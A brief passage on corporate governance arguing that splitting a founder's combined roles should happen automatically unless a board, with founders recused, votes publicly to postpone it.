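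A founder who wants to keep the post can repeatedly find reasons to delay splitting the roles. The split should therefore take effect automatically unless the board votes to postpone it and publishes its reasons, with the founders taking no part in the vote.
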